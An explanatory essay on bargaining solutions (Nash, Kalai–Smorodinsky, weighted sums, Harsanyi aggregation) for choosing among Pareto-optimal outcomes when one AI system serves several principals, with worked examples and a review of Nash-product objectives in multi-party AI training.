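# Bargaining solutions for choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes when an AI serves several principals

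## Why Pareto optimality leaves a choice to be made

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. An employer and a union, for example, both lose from a strike but want different wages. Nash (1950) gave the theory its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem*. The same conflict arises when one AI system serves several principals, which are the people, firms or states on whose behalf it acts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two or more principals who build or buy such a system together and must settle how much weight it will give to each principal's interests.

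One requirement for the system is Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for one principal without being worse for another. This requirement is hard to argue against, because an AI that violates it misses a chance to help one principal without making any other worse off. However, many outcomes usually satisfy it.

Suppose two firms, A and B, share one AI system. A gets a share x of the system's working time and B gets the rest, 1 − x. Each firm wants as much time as it can get. Raising x helps A and hurts B, and lowering x does the reverse, so every division from x = 0 to x = 1 is Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one firm gets all the time. Pareto optimality rules out leaving the system idle, but it doesn't rule out any way of dividing the time between the firms.

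### Utility

To say more about the divisions, we need a measure of how strongly each principal prefers one outcome to another. Bargaining theory derives this measure, called utility, from choices among lotteries. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the construction with pieces of fruit, but it works equally well with machine time. We assign utility 0 to firm B getting no time and 1 to it getting all the time. We then offer B a choice between a quarter of the time for certain and a lottery that gives it all the time with probability p and none otherwise. B's utility for a quarter of the time is the value of p at which B is indifferent.

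In the example, B is indifferent between a guaranteed quarter of the time and a probability p = 0.5 of getting all of it, so its utility for a quarter is 0.5. Its utility for a half share is about 0.71, and in general its utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), where x is A's share. Firm A is indifferent between a guaranteed quarter and a one-in-four chance of everything, and its utility equals its share, x. Economists describe B as risk-averse and A as risk-neutral.

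The numbers are useful because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work Nash built on. If a principal can rank any two lotteries, ranks them consistently, and meets some further conditions on how it treats mixtures of lotteries, then some utility function reproduces all its choices. The utility of a lottery is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

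The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. If we had chosen other reference outcomes for B, the new numbers would have described the same choices. If u is a utility function for a principal, so is au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. So a utility of 0.5 for both A and B does not mean that the two firms are equally satisfied. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) adds that the differences between one agent's utilities reflect its attitude to risk, and that the axioms alone do not justify reading them as differences in how strongly it wants things.

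### The bargaining problem

Each division of the time gives a pair of utilities, one for A and one for B, which we can plot as a point. The feasible set contains every pair the AI could bring about, including those that result from lotteries. In the example, the divisions form a curve that falls from (0, 1), where B has all the time, to (1, 0), where A has all of it. The points beneath the curve are also feasible, since the system can be idle for part of the day.

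Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. If the AI tosses a fair coin to decide between two outcomes, each principal's expected utility is the average of its utilities from the two, so the resulting point lies halfway between them. Other probabilities yield the other points on the line. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple choosing between the park and the cinema, who can agree to toss a coin. Lotteries add a range of compromises to their two options. Firms A and B have less need for a lottery, because dividing the system equally gives them (0.5, 0.71), which is better for B and no worse for A than the (0.5, 0.5) they get from a coin toss for the entire system.

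The Pareto frontier, which here is the whole curve, is the set of feasible points where the AI cannot make one principal better off without making another worse off.

A bargaining problem also includes a disagreement point, the pair of utilities that the principals are taken to receive if they reach no agreement. We assume that neither firm can use the system unless both consent, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single party can cause disagreement by refusing. A principal would thus presumably reject any outcome that left it below its disagreement utility. A principal's gain is its utility from an agreement minus its disagreement utility. In the example, no division gives either firm a negative gain, so this second test does not rule out any division either.

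A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every feasible set and disagreement point. The best known, the Nash solution, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the principals' gains. According to Kıbrıs, such a rule can be understood as a prediction of what rational negotiators will agree on, which is how Nash presented his own, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator would make. An AI that has to act for both firms needs a recommendation. Either way, the rule depends only on utilities. Kıbrıs applies the theory to a negotiation over tariffs between the European Union and a candidate country. In one version, the two sides have exactly the same utility functions as our two firms, so every bargaining solution must treat the dispute over tariffs and the dispute over machine time alike. Some critics of the theory object to this feature, known as welfarism.

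### Points on the frontier and weights

If the AI maximises a weighted sum of its principals' utilities, it still has to choose the weights, which is the same problem in another form.

Let w be the weight on A's utility and 1 − w the weight on B's. The AI then maximises w·x + (1 − w)·√(1 − x). On the graph, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and lines further out have higher sums. The best feasible point is therefore the last one the line touches as it moves outward. Conversely, because the feasible set is convex, we can draw a line through any point on the frontier with the entire set on one side, and the slope of this line gives weights for which that point is best.

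Critch and Russell prove a version of this result for AI systems that act over many steps. They let the system choose at random between policies at the outset, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. This makes the set of expected utilities convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with non-negative weights. They also state the converse, that every policy maximising such a sum is Pareto-optimal, but this can fail when a principal's weight is zero, because the policy may waste something that principal would have liked.

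For the two firms, calculus gives the division of time for each weight w. If w is at most one third, B gets all the time. If w is larger, A's share is x = 1 − ((1 − w)/(2w))².

| Weight on A | Weight on B | A's share of the time | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
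| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing a point on the frontier therefore amounts to choosing weights, and the weights are no easier to judge than the shares themselves. As A's weight rises from one third to one half, its share of the time rises from nothing to three quarters. An equal division requires a weight on A of about 0.41, which nobody would propose on its own merits. Weights are even less informative where the frontier is straight. If B were as indifferent to risk as A, equal weights would make every division equally good, and any other weights would give one firm all of the system's time.

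### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

There is a more ambitious argument for weighted sums. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Its subject is a complete ranking of lotteries by an observer who judges on behalf of a group. The observer could be a government or, in our case, an AI system. Mongin and Pivato set out three assumptions:

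- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The observer's preferences satisfy them as well.
- The observer respects unanimity. If all individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if at least one prefers the first while none prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

By the theorem, the observer's utility W is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, with every weight aᵢ positive.

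Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why the utilities are added, and their reasoning applies to the two firms. In one coin toss, heads gives each firm half of the system's time and tails leaves the system idle. In another, heads gives A half of the time and B nothing, while tails gives B half and A nothing. Each firm has an even chance of getting half the time in either toss, so both firms are indifferent between the two, and an AI that respects unanimity must be indifferent too. Suppose the AI's utility for an idle system is zero. Since its utility for a lottery is an average over the outcomes, its utility for both firms having half must equal its utility for A alone having half plus its utility for B alone having half. When comparing lotteries in which B always gets nothing, the AI must rank them exactly as A does, so its utility for what A gets is A's own utility multiplied by a constant, which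 is A's weight.

Harsanyi's theorem establishes more than the geometry of the frontier does. The geometry gives some weights for each point, but a rule could use different weights in each new problem. Harsanyi's observer has one ranking of all lotteries and uses the same weights throughout. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, shows what each assumption contributes. If the observer respects only unanimous indifference, the observer's utility is still a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but some weights may be negative. The weights are unique, up to a common multiple, only if each individual has a preference between some pair of lotteries about which everyone else is indifferent.

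Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are known and the same for everyone. Critch and Russell point out that the theorem doesn't cover principals who assign different probabilities to the same events, and that a Pareto-optimal AI serving such principals will not in general keep its weights fixed.

Even when the principals have the same beliefs, the theorem does not determine the size of the weights. In the example, the ratio of A's weight to B's is the AI's utility when A has all the time divided by its utility when B has all the time. The firms rank these two outcomes in opposite order, so requiring the AI to respect their unanimous preferences does not determine how it should compare them.

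Equal weights are not neutral, because their result depends on the units chosen for each principal's utility, and those units are arbitrary. On the scales chosen above, equal weights give A three quarters of the time. If we double all of B's utilities, which doesn't change B's preferences, equal weights give A no time. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the individual scales so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that none of the theorem's assumptions support this step. They prefer his earlier view that each observer supplies his own weights.

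This choice matters for current work on AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference aggregation among the standard assumptions about how an AI should serve several people. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews training methods that combine different groups' utilities into one objective, and reports that these methods' behaviour depends strongly on the formula developers choose.

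### Unanimity and moral facts

Choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes is especially awkward for anyone who doubts that there are moral facts. Moral error theory is the view that moral judgements are attempts to state facts but that no such facts exist; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist's position on morality to the atheist's on religion. An error theorist can apparently accept Pareto optimality without difficulty. If A and B both prefer one outcome to another, the AI can bring it about because both want it, without anyone claiming that it is morally better. This justification is unavailable on the Pareto frontier, where any change that benefits one firm makes the other worse off. Any bargaining solution is still a way to choose, so an online essay, *Aligned AI May Depend on Moral Facts*, seems to go too far in concluding that without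 moral facts an AI would have no way to choose when human values conflict, and that alignment would be impossible in principle. But an error theorist still lacks a non-moral reason to adopt one bargaining solution over another.

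## Applying the Nash solution

Nash listed conditions that a bargaining solution should meet in every problem and proved that only one rule meets them all, rather than defending a particular point on the frontier. Osborne (2018) describes this axiomatic approach as specifying properties that seem reasonable and then finding all the solutions that have them.

### The four axioms

Let S be the feasible set, d = (d₁, d₂) the disagreement point and f(S, d) = (f₁, f₂) the pair of utilities that the rule picks. We assume that S is convex, closed and bounded, and that at least one point in it is better than d for both principals. The axioms are:

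- Pareto optimality: S contains no point that gives one principal more than f(S, d) does and the other at least as much.
- Symmetry: if d₁ = d₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then f₁ = f₂.
- Scale invariance: if we replace each principal's utility uᵢ by aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, both in S and in d, then the rule's choice changes from fᵢ to aᵢfᵢ + bᵢ.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if T is a part of S that still contains f(S, d), and the disagreement point is the same, then f(T, d) = f(S, d).

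Symmetry requires the AI to treat the principals equally if it cannot tell them apart by their utilities. Scale invariance means that the arbitrary zero and unit of each principal's utility scale do not affect who gets the machine time.

The last axiom is the most controversial. Suppose the AI would give firm A two thirds of the time, and a new regulation then forbids A from having more than two thirds. The regulation removes only divisions that the AI would not have chosen, so by this axiom A still gets two thirds. But A now gets the most it could, while B gets a third of the most it could, and someone who thinks of a compromise as mutual concession may find that unfair. The axiom also allows a principal to end up worse off when the feasible set grows in its favour, which is why Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it.

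### The solution for the two firms

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), over the feasible points that leave neither principal below its disagreement utility. For the two firms the disagreement point is (0, 0), so the AI maximises x·√(1 − x). At the maximum the derivative is zero:

√(1 − x) − x / (2√(1 − x)) = 0

This gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. Firm A gets two thirds of the system's time, and the utilities are 0.667 for A and 0.577 for B. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, obtains the same numbers for two agents dividing a pie. The product of the gains is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an equal division and 0.375 if A gets three quarters.

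Doubling B's utility doubles the product for every division, so the maximum stays at x = 2/3. Adding a constant to B's utility has no effect either, because it raises B's disagreement utility by the same amount. Under an equally weighted sum, the same doubling reduced A's share of the time from three quarters to zero.

*Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) contains a similar comparison, in which two identical agents divide one unit of charge and every rule gives each agent half. Tripling one agent's cost function changes the allocation under both the rule that maximises total welfare and the rule that protects the worst-off agent. The second rule now favours the agent with higher costs. The Nash solution still gives each agent half. This is an advantage if the tripling is only a change of units, because the other two rules then respond to something meaningless. If the agent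 really suffers three times as much, the Nash solution leaves out a fact that many people would consider relevant.

### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

Only one feasible point has the highest product. If two points shared it, the point halfway between them would also be feasible and would have a higher product.

The Nash solution satisfies the axioms. Raising one gain without lowering the other raises the product, so the maximum is Pareto-optimal. In a symmetric problem, if (a, b) had the highest product then (b, a) would have it too, and since there is only one maximum, a = b. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same number, so the maximum stays at the same point. A point with the highest product in S also has the highest product in any part of S that contains it.

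The harder half of the proof shows that any rule f satisfying the axioms must pick the same point. The argument below uses the two firms as its example.

1. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). For the firms, we multiply A's utility by 1.5 and B's by about 1.73.
2. No point in the rescaled set has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose a point v did. Because the set is convex, the AI could move a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) towards v. The product would then be 1 + ε(v₁ + v₂ − 2) plus a term in ε², which is greater than 1 if ε is small enough. But (1, 1) has the highest product, so v cannot exist.
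3. Draw a symmetric set around the rescaled one, with the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its outer edge. For the firms, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is sufficient. In this triangle, symmetry requires f to give both principals the same utility and Pareto optimality requires the utilities to add up to 2, so f picks (1, 1).
4. The rescaled feasible set is a part of the triangle and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, f picks (1, 1) there too.
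5. Reverse the rescaling. By scale invariance, f picks the Nash solution in the original problem.

The proof relies heavily on the last axiom. The triangle contains many outcomes that the AI cannot bring about, such as one that gives A a rescaled utility of 2, when A's actual maximum is 1.5. The firms' problem isn't symmetric, but the proof takes its answer from a symmetric problem they do not face. Anyone who thinks the principals' best possible outcomes should influence the compromise will object to step 4.

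### Weights that come out of the problem

Every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum of utilities, and the Nash solution maximises the one whose weights are proportional to 1/gain. If a small change raises A's gain g₁ by Δ₁ and B's gain g₂ by Δ₂, the product of the gains changes by about g₂Δ₁ + g₁Δ₂. Dividing by g₁g₂ gives Δ₁/g₁ + Δ₂/g₂. No feasible change from the maximum makes this sum positive, so an AI that chooses the Nash solution also maximises the sum of utilities with weights 1/g₁ and 1/g₂.

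For the firms, the weights are 1/0.667 = 1.5 on A and 1/0.577 = 1.73 on B, or 0.464 and 0.536 when scaled to sum to 1. With w = 0.464, the formula for weighted sums, x = 1 − ((1 − w)/(2w))², also gives x = 2/3. Doubling B's utility doubles B's gain and halves B's weight, so the division stays the same. The weights follow from the feasible set, the disagreement point and the axioms, so nobody has to propose or defend them.

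The same calculation shows that any alternative to the Nash solution that raises one firm's gain by some percentage lowers the other's by at least that percentage. For example, moving from two thirds to three quarters of the time would raise A's gain by 12.5% and lower B's by 13.4%.

These weights change from one problem to the next, unlike the fixed weights in Harsanyi's theorem. Ranking outcomes by the product of gains also violates Harsanyi's assumption that the AI's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If either firm gets the whole system, the product is 0. A coin toss between these two outcomes gives each firm an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The AI would therefore prefer the toss to either of its results, and would want to toss again once the coin had landed. To avoid this, the AI can apply the Nash solution once, to complete plans of action, and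 keep the resulting weights while it carries out the chosen plan.

### Several principals and unequal bargaining weights

The solution extends directly to n principals. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the AI can equivalently maximise

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ)

over the feasible points at which every gain is positive. Programmers generally prefer this form. The function is concave, so on a convex feasible set an algorithm that keeps improving it can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. The logarithm also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the solution never leaves a principal with nothing if the AI could give every principal some gain.

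If we drop the symmetry axiom, each principal can have its own bargaining weight βᵢ. The AI then maximises β₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + … + βₙ log(uₙ − dₙ), which is the same as maximising the product of the gains with each gain raised to the power βᵢ. Suppose firm B paid for two thirds of the system and the firms agree that this entitles it to a bargaining weight of 2/3, leaving A with 1/3. A's share of the time is 2β/(1 + β), where β is A's weight, so each firm gets half. If the weights were reversed, A would get 80%.

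Bargaining weights are easier to interpret than the weights in a weighted sum, because changing the units of a principal's utility does not change their meaning. If both firms were risk-neutral, a bargaining weight of 1/3 would give a firm a third of the time. But the axioms do not determine the weights, so unequal weights need some other justification, such as what each principal contributed.

### Risk aversion

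Firm B gets only a third of the time because it is risk-averse. If its utility were equal to its share, as A's is, the Nash solution would divide the time equally. If B were even more risk-averse, with a utility equal to the fourth root of its share, it would get a fifth. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved more generally in 1981 that a more risk-averse principal does worse under the Nash solution when the outcomes under negotiation are certain.

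The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described a bargaining process in 1930 that helps to explain this, and Harsanyi later showed that it leads to the Nash solution. Suppose the firms are considering an equal division, and each can hold out for one more percentage point of the time at some risk that talks collapse and both get nothing. Firm A would accept a risk of about 2%, because the extra point raises its utility by 2%. The same point raises B's utility by only about 1%, so B would accept a risk of only about 1% and concedes first. At the Nash solution, both firms would accept a risk of about 1.5% for an extra point, so neither has more reason than the other to concede.

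The Nash solution can reflect how risk-averse each principal is, even though it ignores the scale of each utility. Garrido-Merchán writes that ignoring scale makes this impossible, but his own example shows otherwise. Rescaling stretches B's utility curve without straightening it, and its curvature represents B's attitude to risk.

The result is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, since people who fear losing a deal often settle for less. It is harder to defend as a recommendation to an AI. Nobody in the example faces risk, because the AI will divide the time, yet B loses a sixth of the time on the system for disliking gambles. B also has a reason to pretend to be risk-neutral.

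The effect can reverse when the agreements are risky. Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that a more risk-averse party may do better if an agreement could leave it worse off than disagreement would. Suppose the firms can't share the system, so one must have all of it for a year, and they bargain over the probability p that it goes to A. Both must sell their older machines to pay for it, so the loser ends up with no machine. Each older machine is worth as much to its owner as a quarter of the new system's time.

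If both firms are risk-neutral, their gains are p − 0.25 and (1 − p) − 0.25, and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. If B has its usual square-root utility, its old machine gives it a utility of 0.5. B's gain is then (1 − p) − 0.5, and the product of the gains is highest at p = 0.375, so B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62.5%. Because B is now risk-averse, it needs better odds to gain anything from the lottery.

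### Support from models of negotiation

The axioms describe the result of bargaining and leave out the offers and refusals. Nash thought that modeling the negotiation itself was a complementary way to justify his solution. In 1953 he published a model in which both parties state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are jointly feasible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get their disagreement utilities. Almost any division can be stable in this game, because if one party demands a third, the other's best reply is to demand exactly two thirds, and vice versa. Nash therefore made the parties slightly uncertain about which demands are feasible, so that a higher demand brings a higher risk of failure. As the uncertainty disappears, the equilibrium demands approach the Nash solution.

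Ariel Rubinstein published a more realistic model in 1982. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) presents it as part of a wave of theories that represent time explicitly. Two parties take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. An agreement reached one round later is worth only a fraction of what it would be worth now. This fraction is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience.

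Suppose first that both parties are risk-neutral, and let s be the share a proposer can secure. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and gets s, which is worth δs today. The proposer must therefore offer δs, and it keeps the rest. So s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ) for the proposer and δ/(1 + δ) for the responder. They agree immediately. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither party relies on a threat it would not want to carry out.

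The proposer's advantage shrinks as the parties become more patient, and the division approaches one half each, which is the Nash solution for two risk-neutral parties. For our firms, we must account for B's square-root utility. Each firm, when it proposes, offers the other just enough to make it indifferent to waiting. Solving the two resulting equations gives A a share of (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²) if A proposes, and δ times that if B proposes.

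| Discount factor δ | Proposer's share if both are risk-neutral | A's share if A proposes | A's share if B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 0.663 |

Both of the last two columns approach 2/3 because of the indifference conditions, under which each firm's utility from the other's proposal is δ times its utility from its own. The product of the two firms' utilities therefore contains one factor of δ under either proposal, so the two proposals always have the same Nash product. They lie on opposite sides of the maximum, and both converge to it as δ approaches 1.

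If the parties differ in patience, the more patient one does better. MIT's *Game Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes, gives the proposer's share as (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the responder's discount factor and δ₂ is the proposer's. A risk-neutral proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 71% against a responder with 0.8, but only 36% if they swap discount factors. When the rounds are very short, the result approaches a Nash solution in which each party's bargaining weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate. Bargaining weights could therefore be based on patience, though an AI's principals might well object to giving an impatient firm less machine time.

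These models give the principals a practical reason to accept the Nash solution. If they are equally patient and would otherwise have negotiated by alternating offers, it gives them roughly what they would have obtained anyway. But this reason depends heavily on the procedure. Garrido-Merchán remarks that the result of a negotiation means very little unless we know the protocol and the discount factor. The reason is also weaker when there are more than two parties. Avner Shaked found that if three sufficiently patient parties take turns making offers and all of them must consent, every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome.

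### Nash objectives in training AI systems

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If people disagree, a single reward model merges their preferences in a way nobody chose.

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024, since revised and retitled), Zhong, Gao and colleagues proposed learning a separate reward for each party and combining the rewards with a Nash objective. In one example, half the population gives three possible answers rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. When the two halves' comparisons are pooled, all three answers look equally good. When the rewards are learned separately, multiplying the two halves' rewards for each answer gives 0,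 1/4 and 0, so the Nash objective selects the second answer, which is the compromise.

The method first estimates all the parties' rewards jointly, assuming that each reward is a linear function of k known features and that the parties differ along only r underlying dimensions. It then evaluates each policy by the lowest Nash objective consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the highest such pessimistic value. This prevents the system from choosing a policy merely because the data happen to overestimate its rewards.

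Zhong and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons from each of M parties, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most of the order of

C·√[(r² + k·r²·log k / M + log(M/p)) / n]

C is smaller when the comparisons better cover the answers that the best policy would give. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each party halves the bound. The chosen policy is also approximately Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy can raise one party's value by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. The bound on this percentage is M times the bound above. These results apply to policies that give one fixed answer to each prompt, and they assume that the system knows which party made each comparison and that the parties answer honestly.

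Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 artificial parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers. Their method came closer to the best value of the Nash objective than estimating each party's reward separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons. Two methods that pooled all parties into one reward model still fell well short of that value with 3,000 comparisons. The simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so it shows that the method works when they hold, but it didn't test language models or real disagreements. The bounds don't favour the Nash objective either, since Zhong and colleagues obtain the same rate for maximising the average reward and for maximising the lowest one.

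The disagreement point poses a more serious difficulty. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant, large enough to make every party's value positive, and multiply the results. This constant in effect sets each party's disagreement utility, and they acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy.

In the two-firm example, adding 1 to both utilities but leaving the disagreement point at (0, 0) raises A's share from 0.67 to 0.70. Adding 10 raises it to 0.74, close to the 0.75 A gets from an equally weighted sum. The solution also loses scale invariance. With 1 added to both utilities, doubling B's original utility lowers A's share from 0.70 to 0.56. A training objective that multiplies rewards therefore has the properties Nash proved only if developers can say what each party would get without an agreement and measure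 that party's gain from there.

Papers differ in how they set the disagreement point. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) has agents learn by trial and error which options are best, and measures their progress by the product of expected utilities. It subtracts nothing from those utilities, so everyone's disagreement utility is effectively zero. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) calculates a disagreement point instead. Its algorithm first finds an equilibrium of the competition between training objectives, and uses each objective's loss there as its disagreement level δᵢ. It then looks for model parameters that minimise −Σ log(δᵢ − fᵢ), where fᵢ is the loss on objective i, so each objective's gain is the reduction in its loss from the competitive equilibrium.

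*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a way to apply Nash bargaining at every step of language-model training. For each objective, the algorithm calculates the direction in which the model's parameters should move, then combines these directions using weights. It chooses the weights so that each objective's weight multiplied by its improvement from the combined step is approximately 1. These are the 1/gain weights again, with an unchanged model as the disagreement outcome. Multiplying one objective's rewards by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves the step the same, unless the weight reaches the algorithm's upper or lower limit. Bargaining separately at each step does not guarantee the Nash solution for training as a whole.

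Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) also use the Nash product, but to judge algorithms' results, in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*. An algorithm can have a good average score across decision makers while serving one of them well and another badly, so they replace the average with a Nash product and penalise solutions outside the region that everyone would accept. In tests with up to three decision makers, their measure favoured algorithms that found solutions optimal for everyone. Where no such solutions existed, it favoured algorithms that covered the commonly acceptable region well. Their justification for the product differs from Nash's because their axioms include an explicit preference for balance, as well as Pareto monotonicity and symmetry.

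Some methods with "Nash" in their name or description also do not divide gains among principals. Cai and colleagues distinguish bargaining objectives from methods such as Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for an equilibrium between competing policies. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining, but to assign credit within the training process.

A Nash solution can arise without anyone aiming for it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies generative models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, after groups with different preferences have selected the outputs they like. If the groups' preferences are far enough apart, the model approaches the distribution that maximises a Nash product in which each group's bargaining weight is its influence over the selection. In the simulations, when preferences were well separated, the share of outputs that suited a group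 matched its weight almost exactly. A group that made 30% of the selections would then get about 30% of the outputs, whether or not anyone had decided that share was fair. The match was less close when preferences overlapped.

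## Applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and weighted-sum rules

The Nash solution can leave a principal worse off when the AI becomes more useful. Suppose two hospitals, P and Q, share an AI system with three plans that give them utilities of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). Lotteries between the plans supply the rest of the frontier, and both hospitals get 0 without an agreement. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). An upgrade then adds a plan worth (1, 0.7). For any positive utility P receives, the AI can now give Q more than before. But the product of the gains is highest at the new plan, where it is 0.70, compared with 0.56 at the old solution. The Nash solution therefore moves to (1, 0.7), and Q's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

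Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this feature in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). They kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a requirement that better options not hurt the principal who has them.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The rule starts from the ideal point, a = (a₁, a₂). Here aᵢ is the highest utility that principal i gets at any feasible point that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The AI usually can't give every principal its ideal utility at once, so the ideal point itself is normally out of reach. We draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and pick the last feasible point on it. With two principals, this is the point on the Pareto frontier where

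(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

so each principal gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Howard Raiffa had proposed the rule for arbitrators in 1953, and Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms.

The hospitals' ideal point is (1, 1) both before and after the upgrade. Before it, the solution is (0.75, 0.75), as under Nash. Afterwards the frontier is the line u₂ = 1 − 0.3u₁, and the solution gives each hospital a utility of 1/1.3, or about 0.769, so both benefit.

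For firms A and B, the ideal point is also (1, 1), because either firm could have all of the system's time. The AI sets x equal to √(1 − x), which gives x² + x − 1 = 0 and x ≈ 0.618. B gets 38% of the time instead of the 33% it gets under Nash. B still loses time by being risk-averse, but less than under Nash. If B's utility were the fourth root of its share, it would get 28% under this rule and 20% under Nash.

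Doubling B's utility also doubles B's ideal utility, so the fraction of ideal utility each principal receives stays the same, and so does the division. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as not scale invariant.

The new axiom, individual monotonicity, requires that a principal not lose when the feasible set grows while the disagreement point and the other principals' ideal utilities stay the same. According to Kıbrıs, a weaker version called restricted monotonicity is enough to single out the rule. It rules out losses for any principal, but only for expansions that leave the whole ideal point unchanged. The hospitals' upgrade is such an expansion, so the Nash solution violates even the weaker axiom.

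Kıbrıs's proof for two principals starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then some point (t, t), with t = 0.618 for the firms. The part of the feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (t, t) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must pick (t, t) from it. This part has the same ideal point as the full set, so monotonicity guarantees each principal at least t in the full set. No other feasible point gives both principals at least t, so the rule must pick (t, t) there too.

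Every outcome in this argument is one the AI could bring about, whereas Nash's proof derives its answer from a triangle of mostly infeasible outcomes. However, outcomes that nobody will choose can affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose a regulation caps A's share at two thirds. The previous division, 0.618, is still legal, but A's ideal utility falls from 1 to 0.667. The AI now equates x/0.667 with √(1 − x), and A's share drops to 0.48. A loses almost 14 percentage points of the time because the regulation removed divisions that the AI would not have chosen.

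*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) presents the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's dependence on each party's best possible outcome as a kind of fairness, since a party with a better ideal outcome should do better in bargaining. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) suggests another justification, that each party tries to keep its relative concession small. In the original problem, each firm gives up 38.2% of its best possible gain, and any other division would make one of them give up more. The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar rule in his theory of morality. Both arguments depend on a principal's best possible outcome being a reasonable baseline for its claims. That seems plausible if the principal contributed what makes the outcome possible, and less so if the outcome is just something extreme that the AI happens to be able to do.

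### How far the two solutions can differ

Switching between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shifts about 5% of the machine time from one firm to the other. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) works out how large the difference between the two rules can get. It rescales every two-party problem so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), then defines the distance between two rules as the greatest distance between their choices in any such problem.

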